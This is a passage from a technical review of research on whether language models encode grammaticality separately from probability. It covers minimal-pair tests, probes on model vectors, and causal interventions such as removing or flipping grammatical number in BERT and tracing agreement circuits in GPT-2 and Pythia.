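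A sentence can also be common but ungrammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example *The key to the cabinets are on the table*. Speakers often make this agreement error, and the message is ordinary, so the sentence is almost certainly more probable than a grammatical but elaborate one that begins *The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted* and goes on to say that nobody could get it into the lock.

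Acceptability, or how good a sentence sounds to speakers, depends on grammar and on other things such as plausibility and memory. *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died* is grammatical, but most people find it very hard to understand. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died.

| Sentence | Probability | Acceptability | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The key to the cabinets are on the table* | relatively high | error is easy to miss | no |
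| *The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted …* | very low | high | yes |
| *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* | very low in 1957 | odd | yes |
| *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died* | very low | low | yes |

Researchers can compute the probability a model assigns to a sentence and ask people how acceptable the sentence is. They can only infer whether it is grammatical, usually from acceptability judgments.

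### The likelihood objection

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that people can distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones, but language models cannot. On this view, a model's judgments all rest on likelihood, so it will generally favour a likely error over an unlikely but correct sentence. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) similarly describes the models as probabilistic systems that analyse flat strings of words.

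In April 2023, Katzir asked GPT-4 whether *are* or *destroys* was a better continuation of *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday*. GPT-4 chose *are*, although the subject, *duck*, is singular. Katzir offered this only as an illustration and allowed that later models might do better on such examples, but maintained that they would still lack the distinction between probability and grammaticality.

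The example does not isolate grammar, because *are* and *destroys* differ in frequency and meaning as well as number, and a "better" word could mean a more likely one. A choice between *is* and *are* would have been a cleaner test. The general argument also infers what a model contains from how it learns. But a model that learns only to predict text might still compute whether a sentence is grammatical, if that helps with prediction.

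Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object specifically to minimal pairs. People can judge a sentence on its own, while a minimal-pair test only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. Leivada and colleagues call this a double standard. They argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

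They looked for such a threshold in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using BLiMP and a smaller set of sentences from their own earlier work. The best threshold for each model classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A defender of minimal pairs could reply that the comparison is needed to control for word frequency and meaning. Leivada and colleagues see that need as confirming the difference between models and people, because people can judge a sentence without the comparison.

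No threshold on total probability could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings, even for a perfect model of English. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so if an ungrammatical string has probability p, at most 1/p strings can be as probable as it is. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one, so nearly all of them must be less probable than that ungrammatical string. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* and also explain why a threshold fails among sentences of ordinary length.

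### Messages and errors

Their explanation starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message m and either expresses it correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

To simplify this, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* express two different messages. They also assume that writers make errors at a low rate ε, whatever the message, and that each error is one of K possible ones. If the K errors are equally likely, the two members of a minimal pair have the probabilities

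P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(bad) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m).

The message affects the probability of both sentences equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. The good sentence is K/ε times as probable as the bad one, or 1,000 times with an error rate (ε) of 0.01 and 10 possible errors (K). The ratio is the same for common messages and for strange ones, such as green ideas sleeping.

If the two sentences have different messages, the ratio becomes

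P(good) / P(bad) ≈ (K/ε) × P(message of the good one) / P(message of the bad one).

Suppose the bad sentence's message is 10,000 times as common as the good one's. The ratio is then 1,000 / 10,000, so the bad sentence is ten times as probable, even though the rate of errors has not changed. Hu and colleagues found a small case of this in GPT-2, which gave *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*. People rarely write about several moons. Katzir's choice between *are* and *destroys* has the same flaw, because the two words lead to different messages.

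### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used a small GPT-2 model and a larger Llama 3 model for each language.

They first predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be positively correlated, because both depend on the same message. They also predicted a weaker correlation when the meanings were less alike, and measured similarity of meaning with sentence vectors from a separate model. The results largely matched both predictions. But this is weak support for the theory, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even a model that only counted words would give them similar probabilities.

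The second prediction concerns people's ratings of single sentences. Hu and colleagues treat acceptability as a weighted sum of two terms:

acceptability ≈ a × log P(message) + b × log P(errors).

Within a pair the message term cancels, so the difference in acceptability should track the difference in log-probability. They tested this on English sentences from a linguistics journal and Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook, which people had rated from 1 to 7. The two differences correlated in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs with less similar meanings, as predicted, but there was no clear sign of this in the Chinese set, which had only 213 pairs before filtering.

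This prediction relies on errors having different probabilities. If every pair contained one error and all errors were equally likely, the difference in log-probability would be the same for every pair, so it could not correlate with the ratings.

Their third prediction was that probability would separate good and bad sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up and all the sentences put together. The measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. They tried total log-probability and four adjusted versions of it. One of these, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), corrects for sentence length and word frequency:

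SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log p(word | words before it) − log p(word)],

where N is the number of words. The average log-probability per word and SLOR worked best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75. On the original pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

Comparing probabilities within minimal pairs can work even when a probability threshold fails to separate good sentences from faulty ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good sentence is always 1,000 times as probable as its own faulty version, and that message probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of five powers of ten. The good sentence is then more probable in every minimal pair. But it is more probable than a faulty version of some other sentence only 66% of the time, because the differences between messages are usually much larger than a factor of 1,000.

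We should therefore expect poor separation both from a model that has learned the statistics of text well, including the effects of grammar, and from a model with no notion of grammar. The third result removes an argument against language models, but it is not an argument in their favour.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Error rates vary. People make far more agreement errors after *the key to the cabinets* than after *the key*, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that messages requiring several nested clauses may also produce more errors. A higher error rate usually only narrows the gap in probability between the correct sentence and the incorrect one. But if more than half of all attempts to express some message ended in the same error, that error would be more probable than the correct sentence, and a perfect model of the text would fail the pair.

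The theory also assumes that the bad sentence is not close to a different, much more common message. BLiMP's pair *Should Monica ever grin?* and *Monica should ever grin* may violate this assumption, because the bad sentence is one letter away from *Monica should never grin*, a statement rather than a question. This may partly explain why the LSTM trained on Wikipedia, where questions are rare, almost always preferred the bad sentence.

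A more basic limit is that the derivation separates the message from the grammar in how writers produce text, and assumes that a model has learned the resulting probabilities. A model could match those probabilities without representing grammaticality separately. The derivation is therefore a good defence of minimal pairs as a test, but it doesn't settle whether Katzir is right about what a model contains. Researchers have tried to find out by prompting models directly and by examining their vectors.

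### Asking models for judgments

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The sentences covered eight areas of grammar, including agreement with an attractor, polarity items and nested clauses. They also asked 80 people the same question.

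The models were right 57.2% of the time. They answered yes in 74.7% of cases, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The later version of GPT-3 was nearly perfect on grammatical sentences only because it answered yes to almost every sentence. The answers were also unstable, and when a model judged the same sentence ten times, an average of 1.84 answers differed from its majority answer. People did better, especially at rejecting the ungrammatical sentences.

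Hu and Levy argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that asking a model about grammaticality can underestimate what it has learned about language. To answer correctly, the model must know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions, as well as know the grammar. Hu and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to answer.

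In 2024, Jennifer Hu and others re-examined Dentella and colleagues' sentences by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs. They reported scores at or near the maximum, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave more accurate judgments than people. Leivada and colleagues reply that the sentences were already online by then, so the newer models might have seen them in training. They also object to how Hu and colleagues handled answers that did not follow the instructions. For example, Hu and colleagues accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it contained the letter C, which stood for "correct".

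Scores depend heavily on the method, even with the same model and sentences. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared three methods on minimal pairs, using base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax, the models averaged 56.1% when a prompt asked which sentence was better, while a probe trained on their vectors scored 97%. Comparing the sentences' probabilities scored in between. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers about grammatical form but hardly changed the probe's scores.

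He and colleagues interpret the probe's score as the model's competence and the model's answers as its performance. This overstates what the score shows, because the probe was trained and tested on sentences from the same benchmarks. It used the vector of the last token, and in the pair about Monica that token is a question mark in the good sentence and a full stop in the bad one, so a probe could separate the two without any grammar. He and colleagues lowered the score where a probe could also succeed with a random vector for each sentence, but this control does not rule out shortcuts that many sentences share.

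The early results on direct questions are also out of date. The recent models that Tang and Qu used as judges mostly agreed with the human majority. White and Arase's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model reversed the usual pattern, scoring much higher with yes-or-no questions than with log-probability. Hu and Levy's warning still applies to small models and those without instruction tuning, but probability no longer always gives higher scores than direct questions.

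### Probes for grammaticality

If models represent grammaticality separately from probability, a probe might find it in their vectors. Wang and colleagues trained such a probe without human judgments. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe was a linear classifier that used the last token's vector to tell the original sentences from the damaged ones. The vectors came from six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

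They tested the probe on established sets of good and bad sentences. With the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an AUC of 0.79 on BLiMP, compared with 0.58 for log-probability per word. Within BLiMP's pairs, the probe was right 88% of the time and log-probability 75%. This transfer is informative because the probe was trained on crudely damaged sentences, and most BLiMP errors are subtler. On subject-verb agreement, for example, the probe was right in 95% of pairs, against 83% for log-probability. On ellipsis, however, the probe scored lower than log-probability with all six models.

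Wang and colleagues then tried pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. On these pairs the probe did worse than log-probability, as expected if it detects grammar rather than plausibility. On BLiMP, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and log-probability was only 0.23 to 0.31.

The vectors also contain information about probability, since a separate linear probe could predict log-probability per word from them fairly well. But adding log-probability to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve it, so probability seems to add little information about grammar beyond what the probe gets from the vectors.

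Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of 800 or so good sentences and of a similar number of bad ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = average of good − average of bad.

After they centre the vectors, the probe classifies a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. Such a simple probe has little capacity to learn the task by itself. They count a probe as successful if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels and the difference is at least 5 percentage points.

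A probe trained on linguists' example sentences succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 templates with the smallest model and on 94% with Qwen3-14B, the largest. Accuracy was modest even in the five models with the strongest results, where probes for English averaged 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. "Success" in these experiments therefore means that the probe detected a signal, not that it reliably judged individual sentences.

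The signal appears at the word that reveals the error, such as *likes* in *These dogs likes to jump*. Probes on vectors from the word just before the error found nothing, while probes on vectors from the error itself or the end of the sentence often succeeded. The signal was also fairly general. Leaving out tests on the kind of grammatical rule the probe was trained on lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 points, although accuracy was higher on those tests.

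### Separating grammar from its correlates

Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim's probe might have learned to detect probability. To check, they trained it on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule. Instead, average accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +6.1 points, depending on the model. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that models don't distinguish between likely and grammatical sentences.

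To check whether their probes relied on plausibility, Li and Kim trained them on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. A probe that only detected implausibility would do badly, because all the test sentences were implausible. Accuracy fell by only about 1 point on average.

They also tested the grammaticality probes on sentences that differ in properties such as plausibility, truth, or how easy they are to picture. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, and probes for the other properties succeeded in 11.5% of tests on grammar. For comparison, probes trained on one BLiMP template succeeded on 55.9% of BLiMP templates. The remaining overlap between grammaticality and the other properties came mostly from a few datasets.

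To find out whether this overlap explained the results, Li and Kim removed it from the probe. If φ is the direction for one of the other properties, the corrected probe is

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) × φ.

For example, if θ is (3, 1) and φ is (0, 1), then θ′ is (3, 0), and the probe no longer responds to anything along φ. Removing the average direction of all the other properties, or the single property direction most similar to θ, barely changed the results. When φ was instead an average of other grammaticality probes, accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal that the two directions share.

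Li and Kim conclude that their probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, but mostly grammaticality. Their evidence separates grammaticality well from probability and plausibility, but less completely from acceptability. They did not remove the effect of processing difficulty, which is what makes *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died* sound bad. The linguists' examples in their first experiment were also labeled using acceptability judgments.

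### Transfer to other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied their English-trained probes to six other languages. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest models they used.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, log-probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, log-probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
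| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With Gemma-2-9B, the probe was clearly better in every language, but with the small Llama model it was often barely better. On Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models, with 86% accuracy against 84% for Gemma-2-9B. This fits Hu and colleagues' account because pairing the sentences removes the differences in message that make probability a poor guide elsewhere. Probes trained on languages other than English transferred less well, possibly because the models' training text was mostly English.

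Li and Kim tested whether grammaticality probes trained on English also work on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in five models. In the two Llama models, the English probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the language itself. In an OLMo model and in Qwen3-4B, they succeeded much less often, even though probes trained on each language did find a signal. These two models therefore seem to encode grammaticality in several languages, but not along a single shared direction.

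## Information that is encoded and information that is used

A model uses a property encoded in its vectors if changing that property changes the output accordingly. If a model uses the number of *keys* to choose the verb in *The keys to the cabinet rust*, then making its vectors encode a singular subject should make *rusts* more probable than *rust*. A probe cannot test this because it reads the vectors without changing them.

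A small invented model shows how a property can be perfectly readable and still idle. Its vector at the verb position has two numbers, a and b, which are both 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. It chooses the verb by computing

log p(rust) − log p(rusts) = 3a + 0b.

A probe that reads only b identifies the subject's number every time, but changing b never affects the verb because its weight is zero. Changing a from 1 to −1 changes the preference from 3 to −3, and the model picks *rusts*.

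If the formula were 1.5a + 1.5b, the model would use both numbers. Setting b to 0 would lower the preference from 3 to 1.5, but the model would still pick *rust*. Counting only correct verbs would therefore make b look unused.

Experiments that change a model's internal vectors are still uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies in their review used them.

### Removing a property

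Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT-base's vectors and measured how well it still predicted words.

1. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech.
2. They subtracted from each vector its components along the directions the probe used, which made that probe useless.
3. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the subtraction, until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label.
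4. They passed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and checked its predictions.

Any change to the vectors might harm predictions, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results, in percent, for changes to the last layer at masked words. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the masked words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random removal |
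|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency link types | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Entity types | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Phrase starts | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Phrase ends | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The probe read phrase starts about as accurately as the 12 parts of speech, but removing phrase starts lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than 1 point, while removing parts of speech lowered it by 24. When BERT could see the words it was predicting, removing phrase boundaries raised its accuracy slightly. BERT therefore makes little use of the phrase boundaries encoded at its last layer. Removing them had more effect in the middle layers, so a model can use a property at one layer and not at another.

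As expected, removing part-of-speech information from the vectors lowered BERT's accuracy much more on determiners (from 82% to 17%) and conjunctions (78% to 4%) than on nouns (43% to 34%). BERT began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as *rotate* for *and*. General damage to the vectors would not explain this pattern, and removing random directions left accuracy on determiners unchanged.

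The result for dependency links is uninformative. BERT-base's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 820 directions erases everything in them, whether the directions are random or not.

Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the harm from removing it (p = 0.87, with unmasked words). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant. The number of directions removed also varied widely between properties. But the phrase boundary result is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

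### Replacing a clause boundary or a tree

Removing information from an embedding can only make predictions worse or leave them unchanged. Replacing one value with another is a more specific test because the researcher can predict which wrong answer the model should give.

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In *The skater that the officers love is happy*, the main verb *is* falls outside the relative clause and agrees with *skater*. If BERT uses these boundaries, it should lean towards *are*, to match *officers*, when its vector for the masked verb encodes a position inside the clause.

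In one study, researchers trained probes to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions. All the training sentences were in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to capture agreement. At the masked verb, the researchers flipped the sign of every component that pointed to "outside" and multiplied all eight components by four.

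In BERT-base, the probability of the wrong verb form, relative to the right one, was about 8% before the change and rose by up to 14 points after it. Pushing the vector towards "outside" lowered the probability of an error by at most 2 points, but that probability was already low. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction was up to 16 points. The changes had no significant effect where clause boundaries should not matter, such as when both nouns had the same number. Changes in random directions did not produce this pattern.

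Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT's encoding of these clauses is partly general. The probes were accurate at every layer, but only changes to the middle layers had the predicted effect. Even after those changes, BERT still usually gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, so it uses the clause boundary but does not depend on it alone.

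Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, trained structural probes as Hewitt and Manning had done, then froze them and adjusted BERT's vectors in small steps until a probe's output matched a whole chosen tree. They used ambiguous sentences so that both trees were valid. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling*, the missing word is *were* if she saw both the boy and the dog, and *was* if *the dog* begins a new clause.

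When the researchers used the tree-distance probes to change BERT's vectors, its predictions shifted towards the verb form that fitted the chosen tree. A three-layer non-linear probe produced the clearest effects. Imposing the plural tree at any of layers 6 to 14, or at some other layers, made plural verbs significantly more probable. The depth probes also predicted tree depth well from BERT's vectors, but changes based on them had no consistent effect.

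This is the most direct evidence that BERT uses something like the tree distances that structural probes recover. A flexible probe gives the procedure more ways to alter the vectors, so it may have changed more than the tree. The changes are unlikely to have affected only grammatical number, though, because the method also worked on *When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran*, where the tree determines whether the missing word is an adverb like *immediately* or a pronoun like *she*.

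Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment with a BERT model further trained to answer questions. One item was *The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge*, followed by the question of who was desperate. The probes again recovered trees accurately, but the choice of tree had little effect on the answers. The model may therefore encode trees that it does not use for this task, although Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result cannot prove this.

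### Flipping the number of *keys*

Grammatical number is easier to change than a tree, because it has only two values in English. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used a simple formula to flip it. Suppose that a model's vector for *keys* is h = (2, 1, 3), and that number lies along a direction of length 1, b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with positive values for plural. The vector's component along b is

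λ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2,

so it encodes a plural. The altered vector is

h′ = h − α × λ × b,

where α sets the strength of the change. Suppose also that the model's preference for *rust* over *rusts* is 1.5 times the number component.

| α | Altered vector | Number component | log p(rust) − log p(rusts) | Verb chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | *rust* |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 0 | tie |
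| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2, 3) | −2 | −3 | *rusts* |
| 5 | (−4, −7, 3) | −8 | −12 | *rusts* |

Setting α to 1 erases the number, and setting it to 2 produces the mirror image, which flips the number. With natural logarithms, this flip makes *rusts* about 20 times as probable as *rust*, although the words of the sentence are the same. Over many sentences, accuracy should fall to about 50% when number is erased and close to zero when it is flipped. General damage could explain a fall to 50%, but it would not make a model consistently choose the wrong form.

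Hao and Linzen tested BERT-base on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and *is* or *are*. They found eight directions by the same repeated probing as in *Amnesic Probing*. When they used these directions to flip number at every position in layer 8, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. They got similar results with 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points.

The effect of flipping number at a word depended on the sentence. In *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, only *author* shows that the main subject is singular. Flipping number at that word, in any layer up to the sixth, brought accuracy close to zero. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* also shows that *author* is singular. Flipping number at *author*, or at both *author* and *admires*, had no effect in this sentence. BERT had apparently spread the information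 to other positions.

In layers 10 to 12, the changes at first had no effect on any sentence. Hao and Linzen had trained the probes on vectors for subjects, so they trained new ones on vectors for the masked verb. Flipping number along the new directions in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. BERT was using number in these layers, but in the masked verb's vector and along different directions from those the first probes had found.

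Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, also found that BERT can encode number without using it. They removed number information from BERT's vectors for Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. Removing the directions that encode number in nouns harmed agreement at the subject but not at the masked verb. Removing the verb's number directions harmed agreement at the verb but not at the subject. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered number almost perfectly, but removing its directions at the verb had little effect, so BERT made little use of them there.

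They also traced how grammatical number gets from the subject to the verb. Removing it was harmful at the subject only up to layer 8, and at the verb only after layer 9. Cutting the verb's attention to the subject over a range of layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while cutting every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Most of the information therefore passes through other words on its way to the verb.

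These experiments are strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number, but number is a property of a single word. To get the example sentence right, a model must also take the number from *keys* rather than from *cabinet*. Flipping the number does not test how the model chooses between the two nouns. The experiments on relative clauses and trees do, but their effects were smaller.

### Side effects and repairs

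An intervention may change more than the researcher intended. Removing part-of-speech information, for example, may also remove related information about word position or meaning. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its final word-prediction step. This fully restored accuracy on masked words after the removal of the 12 parts of speech, entity types or phrase boundaries. After the removal of dependency link types, accuracy recovered only to 20%, so that removal had also destroyed much other information.

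Hao and Linzen tested for side effects by changing the embeddings of words that are neither nouns nor verbs. Changes along the number directions did not make BERT worse at predicting these words, while changes along eight random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 53 on average. The number directions are therefore quite specific, but this check does not show whether flipping them alters other information about nouns and verbs.

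Hao and Linzen's largest effects came from setting α to 5, which reverses the number component and makes it four times its original size. BERT may never produce such a vector on its own, so the result could depend on unnatural vectors. Weaker settings gave smaller effects of the same kind, which makes this less likely.

A model can also rebuild information that was removed from an earlier layer. In tests on BERT with unmasked input, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, and probe accuracy in the layers above was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can recover the property from what is left. A small effect may therefore mean that the model did not use the property, that it kept another copy, or that the researcher changed the wrong directions in the embedding space. For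 this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution about negative results than positive ones.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The experiments so far changed directions in a model's vectors. Another approach looks for the individual components that carry number. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, ran GPT-2 on pairs of sentence openings like *The keys to the cabinet* and *The key to the cabinet*. They then copied the value of one neuron from the second run into the first. Their measure for the first opening was

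y = p(rusts) / p(rust),

the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one. Suppose y is 0.05 with *keys* and 20 with *key*. The total effect of changing the noun is 20 / 0.05 − 1 = 399. If copying one neuron raises y from 0.05 to 0.06, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.06 / 0.05 − 1 = 0.2.

When the subject was next to the verb, the total effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 across model sizes, but it did not consistently increase with size. Phrases containing another noun lowered the effect, and adverbs between the subject and verb raised it. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

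The neuron results suggested that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. Agreement also relied on more of the same neurons when sentences had more similar structures, which makes it less likely that the model memorized a separate rule for each type of sentence. But the analysis changed one neuron at a time, so it could miss groups of neurons that compensate for one another. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that causal models also share such neurons between languages.

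A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The paper then finds a circuit, a small network of features that together affect a prediction. The circuits for agreement in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, had fewer than 250 features and other components. *RelP* (2025) introduces a more efficient way to find such circuits.

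The most detailed recent study uses the example of *The key to the cabinet*, followed by *is* or *are*. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. They measured the agreement gap G, the average of log p(is) − log p(are), and tested components in two ways:

- Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when average values replace the components' own values.
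- Sufficiency is how far the gap moves when the components take their values from the sentence with the opposite number, as a share of the change from switching the whole sentence.

Suppose G is 3 after *The key to the cabinet* and −3 after *The keys to the cabinet*. If substituting average values in the first sentence lowers G from 3 to 1, necessity is (3 − 1) / 3, or 67%. If substituting values from the plural sentence instead lowers G from 3 to −1.5, sufficiency is (3 + 1.5) / (3 + 3), or 75%.

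Through step 512 of training, the models almost always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the pairs right. It ended at 94.8%, and the remaining errors involved attractors. Accuracy changed little after step 2,000, but the mechanism kept changing. Two attention heads carried grammatical number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later.

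The set of neurons at the subject that reached 50% on both measures generally shrank, though not steadily. In Pythia-1B it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In the finished model, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head could carry the main signal for agreement. The same circuit worked on other sentence types and on Wikipedia text. An agreement test would have given nearly the same score throughout, so the mechanism can change even when the score is stable.

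Researchers can also intervene while a model is learning. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines attention heads that specialize in particular syntactic links. These heads appear abruptly during the training of a masked model. Suppressing this attention kept the model from developing its usual grammatical abilities, but suppressing it for only a short time improved the finished model. This suggests that syntactic attention helps a model learn grammar. The results are less direct evidence of what a finished model uses, because a change early in training affects what the model learns afterwards.

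### Do better trees go with better BLiMP scores?

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with more accurate trees might do better on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with their 32 models. They applied each model's structural, orthogonal and head probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, then checked whether the tree scores predicted the models' accuracy on the minimal pairs.

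Tree scores had no significant relation to overall BLiMP performance for any of the three probes (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Among the areas of grammar that BLiMP tests, only agreement of reflexives such as *themselves* had a significant relation to tree scores, and only for two of the probes.

Even that result may be a coincidence. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe to predict the distance between two words' GloVe embeddings, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This probe measures word meaning rather than syntax, but its scores significantly predicted models' accuracy on irregular forms such as *broken*. A significant relation in one area is therefore poor evidence that models use the trees.

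Most links in a sentence are irrelevant to its minimal pair, so they also looked at the critical link alone. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, this is the link between *prints* and *aggravate*. They used four difficult templates, two for agreement and two for question words, and counted how often the probe and the model were both right or both wrong. In three templates, the two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

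These results may mean that the probes measure the wrong thing. A probe learns whatever directions best predict the annotated trees, and Lasri and colleagues' work on number shows that a model may not use those directions. Graichen and colleagues' review fits this interpretation. It found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntax, with little difference between areas of grammar, whereas the models' performance differed considerably between areas. Publication bias may account for part of the high success rate.

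The scores may also vary too little for a relation to be detectable, a point Agarwal and colleagues make about the head probe. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between tree scores and BLiMP accuracy. With 32 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a fairly strong relation is still possible. The 11 non-causal models also need a different scoring method, which adds differences unrelated to grammar.

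Low variation is a less convincing explanation for the critical links, because scores on those templates varied widely. But the match rate cannot distinguish a model that ignores the link from a probe that often fails to find it. If a probe finds the link in half of the sentences and the model passes every pair, the two match 50% of the time, even if the model uses the link in every sentence.

The third reading is that models do not need whole trees. The small circuit in Pythia-1B supports this for agreement, since it carries the subject's number to the verb and shows no sign of encoding the sentence's other syntactic links. This reading is harder to extend to BLiMP's other areas, where researchers know much less about the mechanisms.

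The first and third readings are both plausible, and a comparison across models cannot distinguish them. Agarwal and colleagues found no correlation, so they did not intervene on the vectors. But there would also be no correlation if all 32 models relied on their trees to the same degree and the trees were about equally good. Chen and Chin's patching experiment changed the distances that probes recover in newer causal models, but left open whether the models' predictions depend on those distances. A better test would change the critical link in these models, as Tucker and colleagues did with whole trees in BERT, and check whether the predicted verb also changes.

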